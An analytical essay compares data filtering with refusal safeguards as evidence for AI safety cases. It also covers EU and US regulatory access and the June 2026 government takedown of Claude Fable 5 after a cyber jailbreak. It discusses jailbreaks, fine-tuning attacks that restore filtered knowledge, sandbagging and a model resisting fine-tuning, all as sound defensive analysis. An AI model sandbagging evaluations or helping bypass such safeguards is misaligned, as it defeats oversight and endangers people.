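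A model may also work out hazardous facts from harmless ones, so the knowledge can be in the weights even if every document is clean. The filtered protein models' gains on viruses suggest that something similar happens with skills. No audit of the corpus can rule this out, so a certificate based on the corpus has to come with tests of the model itself.

Later fine-tuning produces new weights with a new hash, so the old certificate does not cover them. Schnabl and colleagues' system would let a customer notice the change by comparing the new hash with the audited one, but an attacker with a copy of the weights has no reason to check. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one fine-tuning run against O'Brien and colleagues' filtered text model would cost about $50 in computing, provided the attacker already had suitable text.

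A user can also put the missing documents in the prompt, which leaves the weights and their certificate unchanged. When O'Brien and colleagues did this, their filtered models could use the text, but Rathi and Radford's smaller models usually failed to use medical terms correctly even when the prompt supplied them. The difference may come from general ability. If so, filtering would give less protection against supplied documents as models improve.

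A model with web search can find the documents itself. The attacker could have found the same pages without its help, but the model may save a great deal of time by finding, translating and combining them. Any such saving counts against a claim that the whole service lacks hazardous knowledge, even if the weights contain none.

A certificate for Model F's weights can therefore cover another model's outputs if the auditor samples them, but it does not cover inference from harmless facts, later fine-tuning, documents in the prompt or web search. A developer who keeps the weights private can limit the last three by screening uploads, prompts and search results, the same kind of safeguards that protect Model R. After an open release, the developer can no longer control any of those three.

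## What kind of safety claim can each body of evidence support?

A certificate for Model F's training data and a red-team record for Model R are evidence, but whoever approves a release also needs an argument that connects this evidence to a conclusion about harm. Developers in nuclear power and aviation write such arguments as safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as an organised, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. The developer usually writes it, someone independent reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide.

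A safety case states its objective and its scope. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a hypothetical model. The objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. The scope allows for a year of improvements in prompting and software, and for some further training. If changes exceed these limits, the safety case expires and the developer has to write another. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Critics say that safety cases give false assurance because adequate ones are hard to write and review, and there is little empirical evidence on how well they work.

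### Inability and safeguards

In an inability argument, the claim is that a system cannot do the harmful thing "even absent any safeguards" (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024, *Safety case template for frontier AI*). In a safeguards argument, the claim is that the model could do it but users will not get the help. Goemans and colleagues call this a control argument and distinguish it from a trustworthiness argument, in which the claim is that a capable system will reliably choose to behave well. Refusal training has elements of both because it changes what the model tends to do, whereas classifiers restrict the model from outside. An auditor of Model R tests refusal training and classifiers together, so I treat both as part of a safeguards argument.

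The inability argument in *Safety Cases* (2024) has to hold even if the developer publishes the weights and removes every restriction. It requires that the model fail its tests after fine-tuning, that fine-tuning reliably bring out the relevant ability, and that the model stay incapable as people modify it during deployment. Failed tests can't establish that fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability, because a score is only a lower bound on ability.

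In the safeguards argument that Clymer and colleagues sketch, the developer gives up on inability and argues three other things:

- The model can raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one known route.
- While the safeguards and the developer's procedures stay in place, the risk along that route stays below the threshold. Red-teaming and the uplift model support this claim.
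- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the model is deployed.

The claim that the model can do serious harm by only one route is an inability claim about every other route, so a developer of Model R would still need some capability tests. The claim that safeguards will stay in place has the weakest support. For it, Clymer and colleagues rely on the developer's own procedures and a judgement that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. Theft of the weights would disprove that judgement, even if the red-teaming had gone well.

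### A cyber inability argument, link by link

Goemans and colleagues published a full template for an inability argument about cyber attacks. It replaces a broad claim with narrower ones until test results can support them:

1. Deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. This holds for conventional attacks, which experts understand from experience, and for novel attacks, which nobody has seen yet.
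3. For conventional attacks, the system gives no significant help in any of a list of risk models. A risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who finds and exploits flaws in critical infrastructure.
4. The system scores below a threshold on proxy tasks, which are hacking exercises that stand in for the real attack.
5. The exercises and the threshold are good predictors of real help.
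6. The system stays below the threshold in every relevant setup, for instance when it works alone and when a person guides it.
7. The evaluators brought out the system's full ability, and the system did not sandbag.

Nobody can test a model on attacks that nobody has imagined, so for novel attacks the safety case relies on the developer's promise to monitor for them, revise the case, and take the system offline in an emergency. This safeguard fails for an open-weight model, which the developer cannot take offline, and Goemans and colleagues say that a safety case for an open release needs more foresight. Even a developer who could withdraw the model may have strong commercial reasons not to.

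Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined this emergency plan. They took the claim that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days, which rests on three supporting claims and four assumptions that link them. For illustration, they gave the supporting claims probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. These multiply to 0.43, and the linking assumptions bring the result down to 0.2. To be 95% confident in the whole, with equal confidence *p* in all seven parts, the developer needs

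*p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 0.993

That is over 99% confidence in each part, for a small fragment of the argument. The calculation assumes that the seven parts are independent and that the claim needs all of them. Several separate arguments for the same claim might give higher confidence, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge, but each necessary step in an argument lowers confidence in its conclusion.

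### The failure checklist

Barrett and colleagues also published a checklist of 19 ways such an argument can fail, grouped into faulty reasoning, uncertainty about the future, gaps in coverage, and cognitive biases. Several of these failures apply to the cyber template.

Equivocation means using a word in two senses, and "uplift" is open to it. In the template, a model "cannot uplift" a technical non-expert if it does not raise that person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or above. Such a model could still let the same person launch ten times as many crude attacks, which might be an unacceptable risk. Goemans and colleagues recognise this gap and call for a framework that also covers the number and scale of attacks.

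The checklist's warning about unknown attackers applies to link 7. A state may have a private collection of software flaws, and fine-tuning a model on it could bring out more ability than the evaluators found. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the threshold low enough to leave room for this. The argument also has gaps in coverage, because they do not support their assumption that weak elicitation and sandbagging are the only ways to underestimate a model.

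Confirmation bias can affect a developer's choice of proxy tasks. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a developer who notices that a chosen task is unusually difficult and replaces it with an easier one. Commercial pressure discourages this correction, since a model that fails hard tasks looks safe.

The checklist's question about circular reasoning applies to O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, because the filter's key terms came from the papers behind the test questions. Low scores on those questions show that the filter removed the material it targeted, but they are weaker evidence that the key terms covered the hazard.

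To estimate how serious the template's recorded doubts are, Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of a small language model for the probability that each one holds. Seven of the eight doubts averaged between 62% and 73%. The eighth, that a scheming model might resist fine-tuning, averaged 19%. These estimates all come from one model, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

Barrett and colleagues put more faith in human opponents whose job is to break the argument. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch, partly because the reviewers had no strong desire to confirm that the system was safe. To test a claim that a model lacks hazardous knowledge, such an opponent would need permission to retrain the model.

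### Which links the evidence supports

Setting the evidence for both hypothetical models against the template's links shows how little of the chain either one covers.

| Link in the chain | Training record and tests of Model F | Refusal tests of Model R |
|---|---|---|
| Novel attacks (2) | Nothing about attacks nobody has listed | Monitoring may catch new attempts while the developer runs the service |
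| Risk models (3) | Nothing about who will attack, or how | Red-teamers may stumble on a route the list omits |
| Proxy tasks (4 and 5) | Useful only if the tasks match the filtered topic | Nothing about whether the tasks predict harm |
| Results (6) | Low scores, with a reason to expect them | Low scores that may reflect refusals |
| Full elicitation (7) | The record and relearning tests make hidden ability less likely | Nothing until the auditor removes the refusals |

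Evidence from data filtering helps most with link 7, which capability tests support worst. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that developers typically use capability evaluations to argue that a model is incapable, but could in theory argue this from an understanding of the system. A training record supports a modest version of the second argument. It gives a reason to expect the model to fail that doesn't depend on how hard the evaluators tried, though it doesn't explain how the network works.

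A training record provides little evidence that a model cannot hack, because hacking is more a skill than a set of facts. Finding flaws in code draws on ordinary programming knowledge, which a developer can hardly filter out of a model meant to write software. An inability argument for hacking would therefore have to rely almost entirely on tests.

The two kinds of evidence also expire differently. Refusal evidence lapses on the date the weights leave the developer's control, though the developer may not notice a theft. Absence evidence still holds after a theft, but it can lapse without anything changing at the developer. If somebody publishes a better training set for the hazardous subject, or a new way to bring out a model's ability, the old tests no longer show what an attacker can do. A developer could write the allowance for further training into Model F's safety case, as Buhl and colleagues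 suggest, but after an open release it couldn't observe when anyone exceeded that allowance.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI claimed in 2026

Developers' documents mix the two argument forms, often within a sentence or two. In the summary of its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic (2026) refers to two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) used similar language for three models, whose safeguards are meant to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks".

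| Wording | What the evidence could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on Opus 5.5: "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities" | The company isn't relying on inability at this level | That its filters withhold the help |
| Anthropic on Opus 5.5: "does not reach our higher risk thresholds" | The company's tests did not bring out CB-2 ability | That nobody else could bring it out |
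| OpenAI on GPT-5.6: "treating Sol, Terra and Luna as High capability" | The company isn't relying on inability at this level | That the safeguards reduce the risk enough |
| OpenAI in August: "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" | The company had no sound inability argument at this level | That the model had the ability |
| OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra: "meets our Critical threshold" | The model has the ability | That the protections hold |

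"Treating as" is a cautious phrase, because the developer accepts the burden of safeguards without proving that the model needs them. An auditor has little reason to dispute it and should turn to the safeguards. The word "sufficiently" in the claim about safeguards depends on a level of acceptable risk, and readers can't check the claim without knowing that level. METR had the same difficulty when it asked where OpenAI had set its thresholds for gpt-oss.

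An inability argument can stop working as models become more capable. OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High but not Critical in cybersecurity. By 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) put Astra at Critical, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The case for releasing Astra then had to rest on safeguards.

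The CB-2 finding is an ordinary inability claim, and the model may be close to the threshold. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models and wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In an outside review of the same finding for the later Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR noted that the finding depended on human-intensive evaluations. Such tests are probably closer to real misuse than multiple-choice questions, but they are slow and expensive for an outsider to repeat.

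The definition of CB-2 has changed too. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, the threshold used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it reads like a higher threshold. This is the equivocation problem from the checklist, since "not CB-2" can mean different things in documents written months apart, and a regulator comparing them should check which wording applied.

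Some of Anthropic's findings about one model depend on its findings about others. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not reach the higher thresholds because Opus 5.5, which is more capable on most tests, does not. For the smaller Haiku 5.5, Anthropic ran only automated tests and reasoned that the model is well below three others that had not met CB-2. This is a sensible way to save effort, but Haiku 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, which was part of one test, though it struggled to use those predictions to design anything. If the judgement about the strongest models is wrong, the findings that depend on it lose their support.

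Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows why a safeguards claim applies to a service, while an inability claim applies to a set of weights. Because Fable and Mythos are configurations of one model, any inability claim has to hold for both. But Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, so an auditor can't use a refusal test of it to judge Mythos 5.1 or what someone who stole the weights could do with them.

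Although Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 to be below CB-2, it also gave the model broader biology safeguards than it gave Opus 5. These safeguards limit some dual-use research abilities. A developer that doubts its own inability argument can likewise add safeguards in case the argument is wrong, as long as it does not release the weights.

### Finished claims for Models R and F

Suppose that the best audits available to each developer had come out clean. The figures for Model R are invented, and those for Model F combine an imaginary corpus audit with the results that O'Brien and colleagues reported for their filtered models. Behind an API, the developer of Model R could claim:

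> "From June to August, 30 people without relevant training each spent 100 hours trying to get a listed set of harmful answers from this version of the service, using ordinary accounts. None succeeded. At 95% confidence, at most about 10% of such people would have succeeded. Our fastest expert broke the same safeguards in seven hours. This claim no longer applies if we change the model or its filters, if a new jailbreak circulates, or if anyone else obtains the weights."

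The sentence about the expert weakens the claim, but without it a reader could mistake a result about novices for one about everybody. The novice result is direct evidence about the people the safeguards are meant to stop, and filtering provides no equivalent evidence.

With open weights, almost all of that disappears:

> "The model as published usually refuses plainly worded harmful requests. We do not claim that it resists jailbreaks or retraining, and we assume an attacker can extract all the knowledge it contains."

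A developer could still argue that what the model knows isn't dangerous enough to matter, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss after retraining it. Model R has hazardous knowledge by design, so that argument would hold only if the knowledge added little to what attackers can already get from textbooks or other open models.

For Model F behind an API, with no web search, the claim could be:

> "We trained this model from scratch on a recorded collection of 400 million documents. At 95% confidence, at most 12,000 of them contain the listed hazardous material. Users who supplied no documents of their own got no more correct answers to the listed questions than guessing would produce, even with automated prompt search and repeated sampling. The claim covers facts but not skills, and it no longer holds if we retrain the model or connect it to a search engine."

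The developer can say only that its testers found no shortcut, which is narrower than claiming that the hazardous knowledge is absent. The developer has not measured *C*₀, the attacker's cost without the model, and failed attempts to get the facts don't set a lower bound on *C*₁, the cost with it.

With open weights, the developer of Model F keeps more of its claim than the developer of Model R:

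> "An attacker can teach the model the contents of the hazardous papers by retraining it on them, but has to supply the papers, because fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the facts. The model withstood 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of such papers. We make no claim about attackers with more data or computing power, about skills that can be built from public data, or about altered versions of the model that others publish."

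That resistance is real but not large. The claim is still the stronger of the two for open weights, because an attacker has to find knowledge that the release did not provide.

### Using both defences

A developer could combine filtered training data with refusal training and classifiers, so that the defences cover some of each other's gaps. If someone steals the weights, they can run the model without the classifiers, but the effects of filtering remain. If a user of the service pastes in a hazardous paper, filtering doesn't help, but a classifier can block the request. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes a similar point about a safety case that adds control mechanisms to an inability argument inherited from Google DeepMind. Many doubts that would defeat the inability argument alone do less damage to the combined case. For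 example, a model that recognises when it is being tested threatens the inability argument, but not the parts of the case that assume the model is capable and restrict what it can do.

The main objection is in the same list of doubts. The safety case claims that four properties are jointly sufficient, which requires that they share no failure mode. The paper rates this problem as high and leaves it open.

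If two defences each have a 10% chance of failing against a given attacker, and the failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. If half of each defence's failures come from one shared cause, both fail slightly more than 5% of the time. An auditor who multiplied the two failure rates would then underestimate the risk about fivefold.

Filtering and refusals can easily fail for the same reasons. The developer may use one definition of hazardous content for both the filter and the classifier, so both would miss any topic it omits. The same specialists may have written the red team's requests and the questions for the filtered model. A model with web search can also collect hazardous material that its weights lack, and if the classifier misses the request, neither defence prevents this.

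Testing the defences together can hide a weakness in any one of them. If the filter missed some documents, the model's refusals may keep an auditor from noticing. If a jailbreak gets past the classifier, the filtered model may still give a useless answer, and the auditor will count the test as a success for the safeguards. The classifier's weakness becomes dangerous if the developer later uses the same classifier with an unfiltered model. The auditor should therefore test the filtered model without refusal training or classifiers, and test the classifiers on a model that has the hazardous knowledge.

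Filtering may also make refusals less selective, as Lee, Han and Yun's results suggest. A separate classifier trained on hazardous material would avoid some of this loss of selectivity, but the developer would also have to protect the classifier.

Combining defences helps much less when the model's weights are open. None of the combinations that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the hazardous text.

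## What do regulators require, and what have they acted on?

The claims for Models R and F depend on audits that outsiders can carry out only with the right access. Testing refusals requires access to the service and, ideally, to a version without safeguards. Testing whether hazardous knowledge is absent also requires retraining the model and inspecting its training data. Some regimes let a regulator or an independent expert request part of this access. Others mostly specify what the developer must write down and publish.

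### What the European Union can inspect

The EU AI Act gives officials the widest powers. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

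Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. It can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention fine-tuning or weights, but that phrase is broad enough that the Commission could ask for both, though a developer might dispute this. Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

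The Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, is more specific about testing. Elicitation should be state of the art, using techniques such as fine-tuning, and should at least match what the relevant attackers could do and reduce the risk of sandbagging. Safeguards should withstand jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks to a degree that suits how the developer releases the model. The developer also has to leave a safety margin for abilities its tests may have missed (the quantity *m* in the earlier release rule), but it chooses the size of the margin.

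The Code gives independent evaluators more access than any American law covered here. Signatories should give them free access to the model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, if one exists. The Code makes an exception for models similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed an assessment.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates the policy that a hypothetical developer might adopt under the Code. It draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter and includes placeholders for each company to fill in. A regulator can learn from such a document what the developer has promised to test, but still needs access to find out whether the safeguards work.

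### American states and published frameworks

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't give outsiders the right to test anything, so a developer can comply by reporting that outsiders had little involvement.

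Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, usually within 15 days. These include harm from a catastrophic risk and theft of model weights that leads to injury or death. A jailbreak that has hurt nobody would probably not qualify, even if it easily defeats the safeguards.

Two other California bills deal with auditors. As first drafted in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify developers' safety practices, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would require auditors of AI systems to enrol with a state agency, and would give the public a way to report misconduct. A registry could help a regulator avoid unqualified or compromised auditors, but even a qualified auditor can't test a claim that a model lacks hazardous knowledge if the developer offers only a chat account.

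Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits. These could show whether a company followed its own framework over the year, which an outsider can't learn from the framework alone. An annual cycle is too slow to catch a safeguard that fails days after release. Auditors will also learn little about whether the model refuses hazardous requests or what it knows if they only review procedures and records and don't attack the model.

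New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly relies on published frameworks and incident reports, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) observes that new legislation increasingly treats these frameworks as a way to hold companies to account. A law that requires a company to follow its framework is only as demanding as the framework. The paper assesses 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria to find out what each one commits its company to do.

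### Federal testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests models by agreement with their developers. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary process for companies and the government to work together on releases. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that has no legal force and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

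The fullest public description of federal access is in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company promises designated government partners early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Before a broad release, government evaluators can run their own capability tests and attack the safeguards, working alongside Anthropic's staff. The promise doesn't mention fine-tuning, weights or training data.

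| Regime | API | Version without safeguards | Fine-tuning | Weights | Training data | Enough to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Commission evaluation | On request | Could request | Could request, but not named | Could request, but not named | Documentation of sources and filtering | Refusal; absence only on a broad reading of its powers |
| EU: outside evaluators under the Code | Yes | Yes, if one exists | Possible, depending on the developer | Possible, depending on the developer | Limited information | Refusal; parts of an absence claim |
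| California SB 53 | Ordinary customer access | No right | No right | No right | No right | Neither, beyond what a customer can try |
| Illinois SB 315 | Depends on the audit | Depends on the audit | Depends on the audit | Depends on the audit | Depends on the audit | Neither, unless the audit includes attacks |
| New York RAISE Act | Ordinary customer access | No right | No right | No right | No right | Neither, beyond what a customer can try |
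| CAISI, under Anthropic's promises | Before release | Implied by the separate capability tests | Not promised | Not promised | Not promised | Refusal |
| White House accord | Depends on the company | Depends on the company | Depends on the company | Depends on the company | Depends on the company | Neither is guaranteed |

GAO needed only ordinary customer access for its covert test. Senator Hassan, who had requested the test, promised an early hearing on the results and raised the possibility of mandatory testing before release, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Mandatory testing would strengthen claims that a model refuses hazardous requests, but it would help support claims that a model lacks hazardous knowledge only if testers could also retrain the model.

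### No rule asks for evidence of absence

These regimes call for tests, risk assessments, safeguards and disclosure, and let the developer choose the defence. None of them requires a developer to show that a model lacks hazardous knowledge.

The EU comes closest to requiring evidence that a model lacks hazardous knowledge. A developer's technical documentation must describe how it obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered its training data. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists filtering of training data among possible safeguards, alongside training a model to refuse and filtering its inputs and outputs. But a description of a filter doesn't give its miss rate, and developers don't have to prove what data they trained on. The Code also tells developers to elicit a model's abilities by fine-tuning, which could expose knowledge that unlearning had only suppressed but couldn't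 prove that the knowledge was removed.

The developers of Model R and Model F could therefore file similar paperwork under most of these laws. Model F's developer would have paid for filtering, and perhaps for a reference model, but would get no formal credit for the extra evidence. An auditor could still consider that evidence when judging the overall risk.

SB 53 might apply to a developer's voluntary claim that its model lacks hazardous knowledge, because the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models. A company could be breaking the law if it advertised a model as lacking weapons knowledge after its own tests had recovered that knowledge. The law makes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that never tested whether retraining would recover the knowledge might use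 this exception as a defence, which would reward it for not testing.

### Three days of Claude Fable 5

The clearest government intervention over a model's safeguards used none of these laws. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. As with the 5.1 versions, both had the same underlying model, and Fable had stronger safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that, according to a source close to the company, Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected.

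Two days later, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable's cyber safeguards. At least five other companies also called. Anthropic later said the researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

According to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes on the afternoon of 12 June to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. A Commerce Department order followed at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. It barred access by any foreign national, including those in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer whose script checked every minute whether Fable still answered,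 lost access at 9:59 p.m.

Anthropic said that evening that it had received only verbal evidence of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and that other public models could find the same flaws. Officials rejected the comparison. Fortune (2026) reported that they believed the bypass had unlocked dangerous cyber abilities.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, set out the government's case the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the safeguards that separated Fable from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. He said the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks argued that it was hard to call a bypass minor if it let people operate a cyberweapon, and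 noted that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as one. A senior official told Politico the order was a "last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

Officials may also have been worried about Chinese access to Mythos. According to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, the White House suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to the model. If so, the group might have tried to copy it by training another model on its outputs. The evidence is not public, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the bypass. Sacks denied that the export limits were linked to the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

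### What the bypass proved

The government's concern was reasonable because only Fable's safeguards kept ordinary users from abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely. Anthropic replied that the bypass had not exposed any of those abilities. When Anthropic ran tests after the order, Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all weaker than Fable, also found the flaws in Amazon's report. All eight models it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration.

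Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, but an outside expert broadly agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. She called the government's response "way out of line" with the report. Her view isn't entirely independent, because Anthropic gave her the report.

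Even if Anthropic's comparison is right, it covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, which is a lower bound on what the technique could unlock. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by thezvi, suggests an experiment that would address this gap. Testers would choose software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos could exploit but weaker models could not, and they would not tell the attackers where the flaw was. They would then compare attempts using the bypass on Fable with attempts using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. If the bypass gave attackers an advantage, the government's concern would be much better supported.

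An earlier jailbreak had also been public since Fable's release, which gave reason to doubt that the model could resist every expert. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Fable's own documentation reported the jailbreak, by the UK AI Security Institute. The Institute's testers had developed it within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer, multi-step tasks.

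According to an Axios report that Willison quotes, one proposal for ending the standoff was to make sure that nobody could jailbreak Anthropic's models, though this might be impossible. No amount of testing could show that a developer had met this condition.

### How the controls ended

On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed selected partners to use Mythos again. The partners included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

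In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable sends it to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, but Anthropic didn't say how many more. The 99% figure shows that the company fixed the reported fault, but it is little evidence of how well the classifier blocks techniques it was not trained on.

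Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI's judgement is right, the version the government had taken offline already had very strong safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly confirmed that the controls had ended. Bove reports that Lutnick also said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, but that statement doesn't identify a standard that another developer could aim to meet.

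*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release from the research organisation, reports a later outside comparison of four leading models. In July, FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on each model, covering weapons and cybersecurity, and counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
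|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,200 |

These attacks combined publicly documented techniques, so the zeros don't show whether new ones would work, and Fable already had its new classifier by then. But the June order applied to one of the two models that withstood this search and to neither of those that failed it. The government's reason, an official told Axios, was that no other model on the market matched Mythos's abilities. That is coherent, since a jailbreak can release only the abilities a model has. It means the government was weighing the strength of the safeguards against the abilities they restrict.

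### An export control as a safety rule

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the order cited two powers, one that allows interim controls on emerging technologies and one that requires licences where goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

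The law firm Mayer Brown questions whether those powers extend this far. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that it may not have had that authority in June. A customer with staff in Canada has sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's legal powers.

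The nationality rule also cut off the UK AI Security Institute, one of the main outside safety testers of Anthropic's models, as thezvi points out. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). That would be a serious problem because most federal testing in the US is voluntary. But fear of another order may persuade companies to cooperate, and an official told Axios that any future model at Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release.

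Article 93 of the EU AI Act explicitly allows the Commission to seek a model's withdrawal, and the Act provides for a structured dialogue with the developer beforehand. A similar dispute in the EU would at least start with a known procedure, but the Act doesn't define how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawal either.

### Scoring a jailbreak

After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. The assessor scores a technique on four points and adds up the scores:

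- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even if the technique is public and easy to use. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise that level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they cannot lower it.

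On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything in the report. Officials who believed that it gave access to Mythos's special abilities would have scored capability gain much higher. So the scale would not have settled the dispute on 12 June, but it would have narrowed it to whether Fable with the bypass could do anything that other available models could not, which can be tested. A government using the scale would have had to present evidence of that before treating the jailbreak as severe. But the scale doesn't bind any government, and the draft doesn't set a level that would justify withdrawing a model.

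The developer drafted this scale shortly after its own product went offline, and scoring results available elsewhere as zero favours its side of the argument. However, CNAS had proposed something similar before the draft appeared. The CNAS proposal measures how widely a jailbreak applies, how long a task it keeps working for, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can obtain the technique. It also treats abilities that are already available as less severe.

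Scoring a jailbreak by comparison with other models makes the score depend on the weakest safeguards on the market. If a user can get the same help from a rival model for $58, bypassing a better-defended one adds little, and the jailbreak scores low. This comparison, which an absence claim also relies on, is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond to one jailbreak. But if every company used it to excuse its own lapses, none would have to fix a weakness they all shared. SB 53 excludes publicly available information from catastrophic risk only if it is available from a source other than AI models of this kind, so a developer can't use a rival's chatbot to qualify for the exclusion.

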